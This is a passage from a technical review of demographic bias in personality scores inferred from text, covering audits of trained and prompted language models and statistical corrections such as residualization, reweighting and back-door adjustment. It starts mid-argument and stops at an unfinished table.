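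The evidence is strong for the Myers-Briggs types and weak for the rest. Type labels were available for 1,184 of the women and 1,511 of the men. If the error rates were the same for these users, about 170 of the women and 120 of the men were misclassified. Only 232 women and 367 men had Big Five scores, so at the same rates roughly 33 of the women and 30 of the men were misclassified. Extraversion scores have a standard deviation of about 31 percentile points, so the 12.9-point difference in extraversion among men has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 25.

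The researchers also made 20 comparisons, ten for each gender. At the usual 5% threshold, an average of one would be significant by chance even if personality and age had nothing to do with the errors. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25%. Thinking and perceiving remain significant for both genders at this threshold, but extraversion in men and age in women do not. The age difference was larger among men (1.4 years) than among women (1.0), but the difference among men was not significant.

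The sample is also too small to rule out links with the other Big Five traits. Thinking correlates with low agreeableness strongly enough that the misclassified men should score about 11 percentile points higher on agreeableness than the other men. They scored 6.3 points higher, with a standard error of about 6, which is compatible with both the expected difference and no difference.

The amount of text may explain part of the pattern among men, since a classifier has less evidence about men who write little. Gjurković reports that misclassified men had written 2,034 comments on average, compared with 3,145 for correctly classified men, and that thinking types tended to write more. The amount of text doesn't explain the errors among women, since misclassified women had written more than correctly classified women.

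These errors distort trait audits that use predicted gender instead of labels. By the figures above, about 58% of the men in PANDORA and 49% of the women are thinking types, a gap of 9 percentage points. If a researcher grouped the same users by predicted gender, the gap would be about 16 points, because the classifier misclassifies many thinking women as men and many feeling men as women, which exaggerates the difference between the genders.

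### PANDORA-trained models on mental-health data

Aragón, Fernandez-Pichel and Losada (2026), in *Personality Traits and Demographics Analysis in Online Mental Health Discourse*, used predicted gender because the data they studied had no demographic labels. They trained models on PANDORA and applied them to Reddit users from eRisk, a series of competitions on detecting mental-health risks from posts. These users had either reported a diagnosis or served as controls. On PANDORA, the trait predictions correlated with self-report scores at .23 to .33, and the gender model was 87.5% accurate.

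| Condition | Diagnosed users | Control users | Predicted women among diagnosed | Predicted women among controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 134 | 1,153 | 76% | 9% |
| Depression | 312 | 2,795 | 58% | 13% |
| Gambling | 348 | 6,253 | 9% | 18% |
| Self-harm | 297 | 1,914 | 68% | 14% |

Aragón and colleagues found that most of the diagnosed groups had higher predicted neuroticism and agreeableness, and lower predicted extraversion and conscientiousness, than their controls. They did not adjust these comparisons for gender or age, despite the large differences in predicted gender.

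Gender alone could produce some of these results. Women in PANDORA average 5.2 percentile points higher than men on agreeableness. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's predicted scores average 4 points higher for women than for men and have a standard deviation of 8.5 points. A group that is 76% women would then average about 0.3 standard deviations higher on predicted agreeableness than a group that is 9% women, even if anorexia were unrelated to the trait.

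This matters most for agreeableness, because earlier research usually finds low or ordinary agreeableness among people with psychological problems. Aragón and colleagues suggest that members of online support communities may be unusually friendly, but the gender difference is another possible explanation. The gambling group could help separate these explanations, since it has fewer predicted women than its controls, but the paper is inconsistent about that group's agreeableness. Its results section reports higher agreeableness in all four diagnosed groups, while its conclusion mentions lower agreeableness in gambling and self-harm.

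Gender is a less convincing explanation for the other traits. Questionnaire studies also link neuroticism to poor mental health. Women in PANDORA are slightly more extraverted than men, so having more women in a group should not lower its predicted extraversion.

The gender predictions are uncertain too. Two people checked them by reading posts and agreed with the predictions in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. But they checked only the easiest cases, which were the five users predicted most likely to be women and the five most likely to be men for each condition. Someone who writes a lot about an eating disorder may also use words that the model associates with women.

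Aragón and colleagues then audited risk detectors that other teams had submitted to eRisk. The detectors had higher F1 scores on anorexia and self-harm for users predicted to be women, and on gambling for users predicted to be men. Older users were generally harder to detect. These systems predict mental-health risk rather than Big Five traits, but the result shows another way measures can disagree, because F1 depends on how common a condition is in each group.

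For example, suppose an anorexia detector finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of controls, for women and men alike. If F1 is calculated separately for each gender, using that gender's cases and controls, the proportions in the table give .86 for women and .47 for men. The men's score is lower because cases are so rare among the male users that false alarms outnumber correct detections. A gap in F1 therefore does not by itself show that a detector is worse at recognizing anorexia in men.

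### Recent audits of trained trait models

Hilliard (2025) audited two commercial hiring tools, including image-based personality tests scored by machine learning, and found that the differences in personality scores between groups were acceptable. People taking these tests choose images instead of writing, so the result may not hold for text.

In *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a Big Five model on life-story interviews with 1,408 adults aged 55 to 64 in the St. Louis area. Of the predicted scores, only openness correlated significantly with gender, at .13. This suggests little leakage, but it doesn't establish that the model is unbiased. With 1,408 people, any correlation above about .05 would be significant, so predicted neuroticism correlated with gender at no more than about .05, whereas self-reported neuroticism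 usually correlates with gender at about .20. If the participants had the usual gender gap, the model underestimated women's neuroticism relative to men's. But their gap may have been small, since it tends to be narrower at this age. Comparing the predicted and self-reported gaps in the same people would show which explanation is right.

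## Demographic bias in personality scores from large language models

A prompted language model rates posts without any training on trait scores, so its bias has a different source from that of the regression models described earlier. Those models learned from their own samples that a word like "husband" goes with higher neuroticism, and they might have learned otherwise from a different sample. A prompted model's ratings depend instead on the huge body of text from which it learned language during pretraining, and on any further training its developer gave it.

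Pretraining text includes what people write about women, teenagers and pensioners, so it contains stereotypes. These can affect a score in two ways. The model may link a style of writing directly to a trait, for example by treating heart emoticons as a sign of agreeableness. Or it may infer that the author is probably a young woman and shift the author's scores towards the usual description of young women. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which happened.

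Prompted models can also be wrong about a group's average by any amount, because prompting doesn't fit them to people's self-reports. Least-squares training pulls a model's average predictions for women and men towards their average self-reports, at least when the text reveals gender.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts

Peters and Matz carried out the first detailed audit of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*. They randomly chose 1,000 adult myPersonality users who had answered a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. Their average age was 24, and 63% were women. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the ratings across batches and three repetitions. The prompt didn't mention gender or age.

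Predicted and self-reported scores correlated at .29 on average (.27 for GPT-3.5 and .31 for GPT-4). The predicted gaps between groups were much less accurate. Women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did (t = 2.31, where t is the gap divided by its standard error), but the gap was far larger in GPT-4's scores (t = 13.63). Women also rated themselves clearly more neurotic (t = 6.53), but GPT-4's scores showed no significant difference.

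The table converts the t values into approximate standard deviations. For age, Peters and Matz split the sample at the median.

| Trait | Women minus men, self-report | Women minus men, GPT-4 | Older minus younger, self-report | Older minus younger, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.19 | Not significant |
| Conscientiousness | Not significant | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
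| Extraversion | Not significant | 0.48 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | Not significant | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | Not significant | −0.21 | −0.28 |

Predicted scores vary less than self-reports, which can make a gap look wider, as in the earlier neuroticism example. At GPT-4's correlation of .32 for agreeableness, a true gap of 0.15 could look like 0.48, but GPT-4's gap was almost twice that. The neuroticism result is even harder to explain this way, since the real gap disappeared instead of widening.

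These gaps matter when someone uses the scores to select people. Suppose an employer wants the most agreeable 10% of a pool with equal numbers of women and men. If scores are normally distributed, women would make up about 57% of those selected by self-report and 84% of those selected by GPT-4's scores.

### Why the correlations looked fair

Despite these gaps, Peters and Matz found no significant difference between women and men in how strongly the model's scores correlated with self-reports. Both results can hold because a correlation within one gender doesn't depend on that gender's average score. If a model adds half a point to every woman's agreeableness score, the correlation among women stays the same.

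The correlation for everyone together barely changes either. If w is the share of women, and d_p and d_s are the gender gaps in predicted and self-report scores, measured in within-group standard deviations, then

overall r = [r_within + w(1 − w) × d_p × d_s] / √{[1 + w(1 − w) × d_p²] × [1 + w(1 − w) × d_s²]}

With a within-group correlation of .32 and the agreeableness gaps from the table,

overall r = (.32 + .03) / 1.09 = .32

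The extra points for women slightly raise the correlation between predicted and self-reported agreeableness, because women do report being a little more agreeable. But the points also spread out the predictions without adding information about individuals, which lowers the correlation by about the same amount. Consistent with this, the correlations with self-reports did not change significantly when the researchers removed the gender gap by standardizing the predicted scores separately for women and men.

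However, the comparison between women and men is not very precise. With 369 men and 631 women, a true difference of .10 between the two correlations would go undetected more than half the time.

### Larger errors for men

Peters and Matz also found that both models made larger errors on average for men than for women when scoring conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They suggest that women may reveal more accurate information about themselves online, or that the models' training may have introduced a bias.

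A simpler explanation is that the models' scores were too high or too low for everyone, and the gender gaps added to this error for one group. For GPT-4, this explanation correctly predicts which group had the larger error on all four traits with a significant difference.

| Trait | GPT-4's scores overall | Group with higher scores relative to self-reports | Group with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
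| Conscientiousness | Too low | Women | Men |
| Agreeableness | Too low | Women | Men |
| Extraversion | Too high | Women | Women |
| Neuroticism | Too high | Men | Men |

Suppose women and men both average 3.6 on self-reported agreeableness, but a model gives women an average of 3.3 and men 3.0. Women's scores are 0.3 points too low on average and men's are 0.6 too low, even if the model ranks people equally well within each gender. Adding 0.45 to everyone's score would make the two average errors equal in size, at 0.15 too high for women and 0.15 too low for men, but women would still average 0.3 points higher than men. So comparing error sizes can make a model look fair when its scores still favour one group.

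### Age differences

GPT-4 scored older users higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism than younger users, which matched the direction of the differences in the questionnaires. It exaggerated the difference in conscientiousness and added one in agreeableness that the questionnaires didn't show. Its errors were about the same size for both age groups.

GPT-3.5 did worse. It rated older users as less open than younger ones, although they reported more openness, and its errors on openness and conscientiousness were larger for them. In the OECD survey described earlier, older adults were less open than younger ones in most countries. GPT-3.5 may therefore have reproduced a pattern that is common in the general population but wrong for these Facebook users. Their average age was only 24, so many of the "older" users were just past their teens or student years. As with gender, the correlations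 within the two age groups did not differ significantly.

Peters and Matz suggest that such errors may arise because the models share biases with human observers. For 68 users whose Facebook friends had rated them, GPT's conscientiousness scores agreed better with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own answers, though 68 people are too few to be confident about the explanation.

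### Telling the model the author's gender or age

If a model guesses an author's gender or age from a text, telling it the correct one might improve its personality scores. Ji and colleagues tested this in 2023 with an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and English tweets from PAN 2015, the competition dataset described earlier. They asked the model to reason step by step and rate each Big Five trait "low" or "high". In two further runs, they added a sentence stating the author's gender or age group.

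ChatGPT's average accuracy fell from 55.5% to 55.2% when gender was stated and to 54.0% when age was stated. It also rated more women as high in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness when gender was stated, and was more likely to rate older people as low in openness when age was stated.

The openness results show that stating a person's gender can make ChatGPT's scores more biased. By self-report, 51% of the women and 52% of the men were high in openness. ChatGPT put 75% of the women and 70% of the men in the high group when gender was not stated, and 82% and 68% when it was. The gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 14, even though the self-reports showed almost no gap.

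The drop in accuracy is much less certain. With 294 users and five traits there were 1,470 ratings, so the drop with gender is about four extra mistakes and the drop with age about 22. Ji and colleagues give no significance test. They also split people at the average score, so someone just above it counts as "high" and someone just below it as "low". Only 20 users were 50 or older. The paper lists 174 women and 174 men, which is more than the total of 294, but its percentages fit 147 of each, so 174 is probably a typing error.

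The earlier regressions on gender and age showed that demographic information can improve predictions. Those regressions estimated the group differences from data, whereas a prompted model uses its own estimates. If those estimates are wrong, information about the author's gender makes the scores worse.

### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested newer models on trait scores, but most didn't compare demographic groups. Marengo and colleagues controlled for sex and age in their Italian Facebook study, but this doesn't show whether the ratings work equally well for women and men, and the main results don't give separate figures for each. Only 50 of the 1,214 users were 36 or older.

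The same study found that ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed far more closely with each other than with users' scores on a short questionnaire. Even with sex and age held constant, the two models' ratings correlated at .58 to .83, depending on the trait. The models may be detecting something real that the questionnaire measures badly, or they may make the same mistakes when inferring personality from certain kinds of posts. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a score is unbiased.

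In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, to score personality from interview transcripts of 518 American adults. Its scores correlated poorly with self-reports (−.09 to .16). They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on most of the transcripts. On the rest, its scores correlated with self-reports at .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness.

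Fine-tuning may have reintroduced confounding that prompting avoids. The participants came from five earlier studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people, students and other local adults, and each study asked different questions. A fine-tuned model could identify firefighters from their transcripts and learn their average score, whereas the prompted GPT-5 mini had no access to that average. Correlations within each of the five groups would show how much this contributed to the results. The sample was balanced by sex and included 116 people who were not White, but Zhu and colleagues don't break down their main results by sex or race.

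Prompting has worked better in some other settings. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a guided conversation with a model correlated with questionnaire scores at .38 to .58. Wright and colleagues also found good agreement, as described earlier, but they did not test whether results differ by age, gender or race, according to the University of Michigan's news release *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*. Higher accuracy wouldn't rule out such differences, since GPT-4's agreeableness scores had a large gender gap that hardly affected the correlation.

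### What models infer about the author

More recent evidence on whether models guess an author's demographics comes from tasks other than personality scoring. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested how well models with internet access could identify the demographics of social media users. All the models gave answers even for suspended accounts, where they had very little information. GPT-based models were less accurate about the age and socioeconomic status of female users, and one small Llama model never classified anyone as female. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about group differences.

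Models can also be confidently wrong about age. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, from a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote casually about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer and, separately, to estimate the writers' ages without any options.

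| Model | Correct matches | Boy's answer matched to an adult | Boy's age estimated correctly without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 0% |
| Random matching | 33% | 67% | |

In the last column, an estimate counts as correct if it is within three years of 17 or gives a range that includes 17. The weaker models seem to have treated formal writing as a sign of maturity. Average stated confidence was also high among the bottom three, at 73% to 88%. But the study used only three texts, which go against the stereotype by design, so these figures don't show how often models misjudge age in ordinary posts.

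If the same thing happens in personality scoring, a standard audit could miss much of it. Suppose a model gives higher conscientiousness scores to anyone whose writing looks adult. It would then favor teenagers who write formally over adults who write casually. Comparing average scores by actual age would show only part of this effect, because these misjudged writers would narrow the gap between the two averages. Lee's results do not show whether this happens, since the models gave no trait scores.

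Audits are also difficult because models respond differently to different cues of the same identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measured how cues that a user was Black or White changed the medical, salary and legal advice given by three models, including GPT-5.2, across thousands of questions. Each cue was a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or, for Black users, African American dialect.

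The type of cue mattered more than the group it indicated. Changes for Black and White users correlated at about .98 when the cue type was the same, while changes for the same group correlated at only about .66 across different cue types. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues produced more favourable answers for Black users and others produced less favourable ones.

This study examined advice, but it suggests a problem with auditing a personality scorer by comparing its scores for the same posts under a woman's name and a man's name. This test measures only the effect of the name, so it could find no difference even if the scores depend on dialect, topics or style in the posts themselves.

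Some studies instead infer demographics from personality. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set. GPT-4o had simulated the answers using a student population that was 79% female. Women made up 26% of the characters GPT-4o described and 91% of those GPT-3.5 described.

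The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, a trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's system that is associated with low agreeableness and low conscientiousness. The share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o but stayed below 1% in GPT-3.5. Amidei and colleagues warn that this kind of association could present minority identities as a sign of mental disorder. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4o would rate a non-binary person's posts as less agreeable, and researchers couldn't detect such a bias with PANDORA because it has no labels for non-binary users.

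*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) found that the personality given to a character affected gender stereotyping in stories. This result also concerns generated text, not the scoring of real people.

### Changing the prompt or recalibrating the scores

Erasure methods edit a model's internal representations, which users of commercial models usually can't do, so these users have to change the prompt or the scores. One way to change the scores is the standardization that Peters and Matz used, which makes women's and men's averages equal. This removes GPT-4's false gap in extraversion, but it also removes the small real gap in agreeableness and can't restore the missing gap in neuroticism. Standardization requires gender labels as well.

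Recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low overall. A conference poster by Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn (2026), *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models’ Representations*, examined how models represent people's judgments of themselves and others. The models exaggerated people's tendency to rate themselves favourably, but targeted prompts and anchoring to real data reduced this error. The poster did not test for demographic bias, and correcting an overall error can leave a gender gap in place, as the agreeableness example showed.

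Averaging repeated ratings doesn't reduce bias. Marengo and colleagues found that averaging made GPT-4o's scores much more consistent, but if every rating is too high for women, the average will be too high as well.

Assigning a model a demographic identity has given mixed results on another task, judging sexism in social media posts. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) told models to judge posts as a person of a given gender or age group would. Age instructions brought GPT-4, Mistral and Qwen closer to human annotators in the same age group, but didn't help GPT-4o. Gender instructions did not reliably reduce bias.

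The most promising prompt is Lee's, which adds one sentence stating that writers adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol's correct matches rose from 63% to 84%. Claude Fable 5 went from getting nearly every match right to getting all of them right, and the three weakest models did not improve detectably. Nobody has shown that the sentence also makes trait scores fairer.

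Extra context can also reduce accuracy. When Lee told the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, which was true, Claude Fable 5's correct matches fell from 94% to 69%. Describing the texts as a written survey had no such effect. A researcher who tells a model that some posts come from a student forum should therefore check whether that detail alone changes the scores.

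## Adjusting for demographics in the analysis, the sample or the model

Besides adjusting the scores, researchers who train their own trait model can use demographic labels to change the regression, the training sample or the model's inputs. With some of these methods, the model can score a new person only if their gender or age is known.

| Method | How it uses the labels | Labels needed for new people? |
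|---|---|---|
| Covariate adjustment | Adds gender and age to a regression | Yes, for everyone in the analysis |
| Residualization | Subtracts what gender and age predict | Yes, unless it changes only the training scores |
| Matching and reweighting | Balances the sample | No, if used only for training |
| Within-group standardization | Compares each person with their own group | Yes |
| Back-door adjustment | Trains with the label, then averages over it | No |
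| Demographic inputs | Gives the label to the model | Yes, or a guess |

### Why adjusted word lists don't make an adjusted predictor

Covariate adjustment means adding the confounder to the regression. Schwartz and colleagues used it to find out which words go with each trait. They fitted a separate regression for every word, phrase and topic:

trait score = a + b × use of the word + c × gender + e × age

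The coefficient b measures how the trait varies with use of the word among people of the same gender and age. Because the researchers tested many features, they divided their significance threshold of 0.001 by the number of tests. An earlier study of 406 bloggers did not control for gender or age, although about 75% of the bloggers were women.

The phrase "love you" was on the adjusted list for extraversion, and women use it more than men. Suppose that women use it 0.5 standard deviations more, that the two groups are equally extraverted on average, and that within each group extraversion rises by 0.1 standard deviations with each standard deviation of use. The regression then gives the phrase a coefficient, b, of 0.1 and women a gender coefficient of −0.05, which cancels the effect of their greater use. If a researcher copies b into a scoring formula but leaves out the gender term, women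 score 0.05 standard deviations higher than men on average. A model with thousands of words can accumulate many such differences.

Schwartz and colleagues didn't use the adjusted coefficients in their predictive models. They fitted new weights to the raw trait scores, using language alone. In an extra test, they kept only the features that correlated significantly with the trait, again without controls, and accuracy did not change significantly. Selecting the features with controls would not have removed the demographic confounding, because they would still have fitted the weights to the raw scores.

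### Residualization

Residualization subtracts the part of a variable that demographics predict:

residual = value − (a + b × gender + c × age)

Trait scores, word frequencies and predicted scores can all be residualized. Regressing residualized trait scores on residualized word frequencies gives the same word coefficients as covariate adjustment.

Residualizing only the trait scores in the training data is more convenient, because the finished model then needs no demographic labels for new people, but it removes less of the confounding. In the "love you" example, women and men already have the same average extraversion, so residualizing extraversion by gender changes nothing. A model trained on the phrase would still score women about 0.05 standard deviations higher than men. Residualizing the predicted scores removes that difference, but only for people whose gender is known.

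The formula above also assumes that age has a straight-line effect and that the gender gap is the same at every age. The gap in neuroticism is wider among young adults, so a researcher would need to add a gender × age term to remove it at all ages.

In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) extracted five new traits from the vocabulary of Facebook posts by 49,139 users, rather than predicting Big Five scores. They used factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated variables with a few underlying ones. They then tested how well the traits predicted other facts about the users, and repeated the analysis after residualizing out age and gender.

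The table gives results from Kulkarni and colleagues' 2017 preprint. The figures are AUCs for Facebook likes and correlations for everything else. The Big Five row covers individual answers to extra personality questions, not trait scores.

| Outcome | Age and gender only | Language factors | Residualized factors | Residualized factors plus age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of friends | .052 | .125 | .140 | .160 |
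| Income | .283 | .362 | .285 | .361 |
| IQ | .162 | .361 | .353 | .370 |
| Facebook likes | .555 | .601 | .563 | .609 |
| Big Five answers | .072 | .178 | .167 | .185 |
| Life satisfaction | .053 | .165 | .232 | .211 |
| Depression | .103 | .293 | .187 | .289 |

The language factors seem to have predicted income partly because they reflected age and gender. The correlation fell from .362 to .285 after residualization and returned to .361 when the researchers added age and gender back.

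For the Big Five answers, the correlation fell only from .178 to .167. Versions with 10 and 30 factors gave similar results (.191 to .182 and .215 to .197), so the losses ranged from 5% to 8%. Most of what these factors captured about personality was therefore not age or gender. But these figures average over questions about all five traits, which could hide a larger loss for neuroticism or agreeableness.

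Some of the other changes seem due to chance. If the residualized factors and demographics carried separate information about depression, together they should reach about √(.187² + .103²) = .21, well below the reported .289. The IQ result also depends on the number of factors, barely changing with five but falling from .395 to .291 with 10.

After age and gender were residualized out, one of the five factors reflected the language of Indian users, with words such as "india" and "world-cup", even though the researchers had excluded users who said they were not from the United States. Factor analysis extracts the strongest shared patterns in the data, and without age and gender, a cultural difference became one of the top five. A trait model adjusted for age and gender could likewise be confounded by country.

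### Matching and reweighting the sample

Researchers can also balance the training data so that gender no longer helps predict the trait. In matching, they pair people who differ in the trait but have the same gender and age, and train the model to tell the two apart. If a pair consists of two 25-year-old women, one high and one low in agreeableness, recognizing that both are women doesn't help the model tell which is which.

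Subsampling discards people until every combination of gender and trait level is equally common. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others:

weight = share expected if gender and trait were unrelated / actual share

Suppose 120 of the 200 women in a sample are high in neuroticism, but only 80 of the 200 men are. If gender and neuroticism were unrelated, 100 women would score high. Each high-scoring woman gets a weight of 100/120 = 0.83, and each of the 80 low-scoring women gets 100/80 = 1.25. The men's weights are the reverse. In the weighted sample, half of each gender is high in neuroticism, so a word that indicates only gender no longer helps predict neuroticism. A phrase like "love you" can still raise women's predicted scores, because it also predicts neuroticism within each gender.

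In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) tested matching and subsampling on tasks other than personality prediction. In one, a classifier predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles. The confounder was gender, which the researchers inferred from first names. They sampled the training and test sets so that the relationship between gender and city differed between the two. For example, most New Yorkers might be men in the training set and women in the test set.

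When the relationship changed a lot, subsampling was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, while matching was no better than ordinary logistic regression. But subsampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods at telling positive from negative film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so if half of all reviews were positive, four groups of equal size could contain at most 10% of the data.

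Reweighting can also make two groups comparable in an analysis. In the 2026 study of mental-health forums by Aragón and colleagues, described earlier, the gender model classified 76% of users with anorexia as women but only 9% of the controls. To give the controls the same gender mix, a researcher would count each woman among them 0.76/0.09 = 8.4 times and each man 0.26 times. Large weights make the results less precise, which the effective sample size measures:

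effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the 1,153 controls would give about as much precision as 178 equally weighted users. With 134 users in the anorexia group, that would usually be enough to detect a remaining difference of 0.3 standard deviations in predicted agreeableness. But the study used predicted gender, and errors in those predictions would leave some confounding.

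A similar method corrects averages from unrepresentative social media samples. It weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Women made up 62% of Schwartz and colleagues' Facebook users, so to represent a population that is half women, each woman would get a weight of 0.81 and each man a weight of 1.32. To correct for gender, age and education together, a researcher needs population figures for each combination of the three, usually from a census.

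These weights correct the mix of groups but not errors in the scores. If a model overestimates women's agreeableness by 0.3 points but is accurate for men, the weighted average for a population that is half women will still be 0.15 points too high. The weights also don't correct for any differences between 60-year-olds who post on Reddit and other 60-year-olds.

### Standardizing scores within groups

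Within-group standardization compares each predicted score with those of people in the same group:

standardized score = (predicted score − group average) / group standard deviation

The groups then have the same average and spread, and the order of people within each group does not change. Peters and Matz used this method to remove the gender gaps from GPT's scores, but it removes real gaps as well as false ones.

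If self-report scores are available for each group, a researcher can keep the real gap by fitting a separate regression in each:

corrected score = a(group) + b(group) × predicted score

The average corrected score then matches the average self-report in every group. The separate slopes also correct for the predictions being more informative in some groups than in others.

On agreeableness, GPT-4 put women 0.89 standard deviations above men, while the self-report gap was only 0.15. Correcting the scores by gender would bring the gap down to 0.15 on the questionnaire's scale. But GPT-4's agreeableness scores correlated with self-reports at only .32, so the corrected scores would spread only 0.32 times as widely as the self-reports. Relative to that spread, the gap would be 0.47. If someone selected the top 10% from equal numbers of women and men, the share of women would be:

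| Scores used for selection | Women among those selected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, uncorrected | 84% |
| GPT-4, corrected by separate regressions | 70% |
| Self-report | 57% |
| GPT-4, standardized within gender | 50% |

So even when the averages are correct for both women and men, selection by predicted score still exaggerates the difference between them.

### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment comes from causal inference, the study of how to estimate causes and effects from data. Landeiro and Culotta adapted it for text classifiers that must work when a confounder's influence changes. They add gender to the text features and train the classifier on both. For a new text, they calculate the prediction once as if the author were a woman and once as if the author were a man, then average the two:

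p(trait | text) = sum over genders of p(trait | text, gender) × p(gender)

Suppose the classifier gives a text a 70% chance of coming from a highly agreeable author if the author is a woman and 50% if the author is a man. If the training data has equal numbers of women and men, the final score is the average, 60%. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the author's gender, so the same text gets the same score whether a woman or a man wrote it.

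The method works only if the classifier attributes gender's effect to the gender feature instead of to words. This is difficult because the usual penalty on squared weights favours spreading an effect over many features. Imagine 100 words that each reveal gender perfectly. The gender feature would then account for only 1/101 of the effect, and the words would account for the rest. Landeiro and Culotta's solution is to multiply the gender feature by a constant, v. In this simplified case, its share of the effect becomes

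v² / (v² + 100)

This is 50% at v = 10 and 99% at v = 100. In the city experiment, where the words were less redundant, accuracy under a strong shift started to level off at v = 10 and was about 15 points higher than with a very small v. The weights of gendered words such as "makeup" and "bestie" moved close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of their weight.

With v = 10, back-door adjustment was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when gender's relationship with city changed greatly, and about two points less accurate when that relationship stayed the same. In an earlier paper, *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta reported an improvement from 60% to 81% in one setting.

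The gain for Big Five prediction would probably be much smaller, because gender is only weakly related to the traits. In the city experiment, the correlation between gender and city could shift by 1.6, from .8 in the training data to −.8 in the test data. Gender and neuroticism correlate at about .2, so moving to a population with no gender gap in neuroticism would shift the correlation by only about .2. The adjustment didn't improve accuracy in the city experiment when the shift was that small.

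Smaller shifts mattered more when the classifier predicted US politicians' parties from tweets, with healthcare as the confounding topic. In this task, the shift happened naturally over time. At a shift of .4, the ordinary classifier's F1 score had fallen from .785 to .64, and back-door adjustment scored about eight points higher.

Controlling for gender can also reduce accuracy slightly, as it did when Landeiro and Culotta classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Women and men wrote similar reviews, and a classifier could identify the author's gender with an F1 score of only .64. Omitting a confounder causes a bias equal to

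effect of the confounder on the outcome × its association with the text

When the second number is near zero, there is little bias to remove, and the extra feature mostly adds noise. This is less of a concern when predicting personality from Facebook posts, which reveal gender clearly.

Wrong labels weaken the adjustment too. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, deliberately changed some of the gender labels in the training data. The standard deviation of the F1 score across test conditions rose from .028 with correct labels to .062 with 20% of them wrong, so the classifier was more sensitive to changes in gender's influence.

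One remedy they propose is to discard people whose predicted gender is uncertain. Another estimates the true correlation between gender and the outcome:

true correlation = observed correlation × √(1 + error variance / gender variance)

An algorithm then changes some gender labels until the correlation in the data matches the estimate. This improved the prediction of Twitter users' locations and of whether they smoked. If the correlation between gender and agreeableness were weaker in the data than in the estimate, though, the algorithm would relabel some disagreeable women as men and some agreeable men as women. The labels would then contain information about agreeableness, and controlling for them could remove part of the trait.

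The method also works with newer text representations, because the label is an extra number added alongside them. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applied it to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder, using either word features or embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model. Researchers who pool trait data from several platforms could adjust for platform in the same way.

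### Giving demographic information to the model

The methods so far try to stop a model from relying on demographics. Other methods give the model demographics on purpose, because the same word can mean different things when different people use it. *Residualized Factor Adaptation for Community Social Media Prediction Tasks* (Zamani, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "bike". In San Francisco, frequent use of the word may be a sign that people exercise, while in Mobile, Alabama, it may refer to motorbikes.

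User-factor adaptation, which Veronica Lynn and others introduced in 2017, handles this by multiplying each language feature by each demographic factor. With one word and one factor, the model is

prediction = a + w₀ × word + w₁ × (word × factor)

If the factor is 0 for men and 1 for women, the word's weight is w₀ for men and w₀ + w₁ for women. This allows for effect modification, which an ordinary gender control does not. With race as the factor, a depression model could give "I" a positive weight for White authors and a weight near zero for Black authors, as Rai and colleagues' results suggest it should.

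Residualized control keeps the demographics and the language in separate models. The first predicts the outcome from demographics alone, and the second uses language to predict the first model's errors. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Zamani and colleagues combined this with factor adaptation by giving the second model both the original and the multiplied features, a method they call residualized factor adaptation.

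They tested all these methods on US counties, not individuals. They predicted life satisfaction, two health outcomes and two housing-market outcomes from tweets and 11 census variables, including age, race, education and income. The table shows the share of variance explained.

| Method | Life satisfaction | Average of five outcomes |
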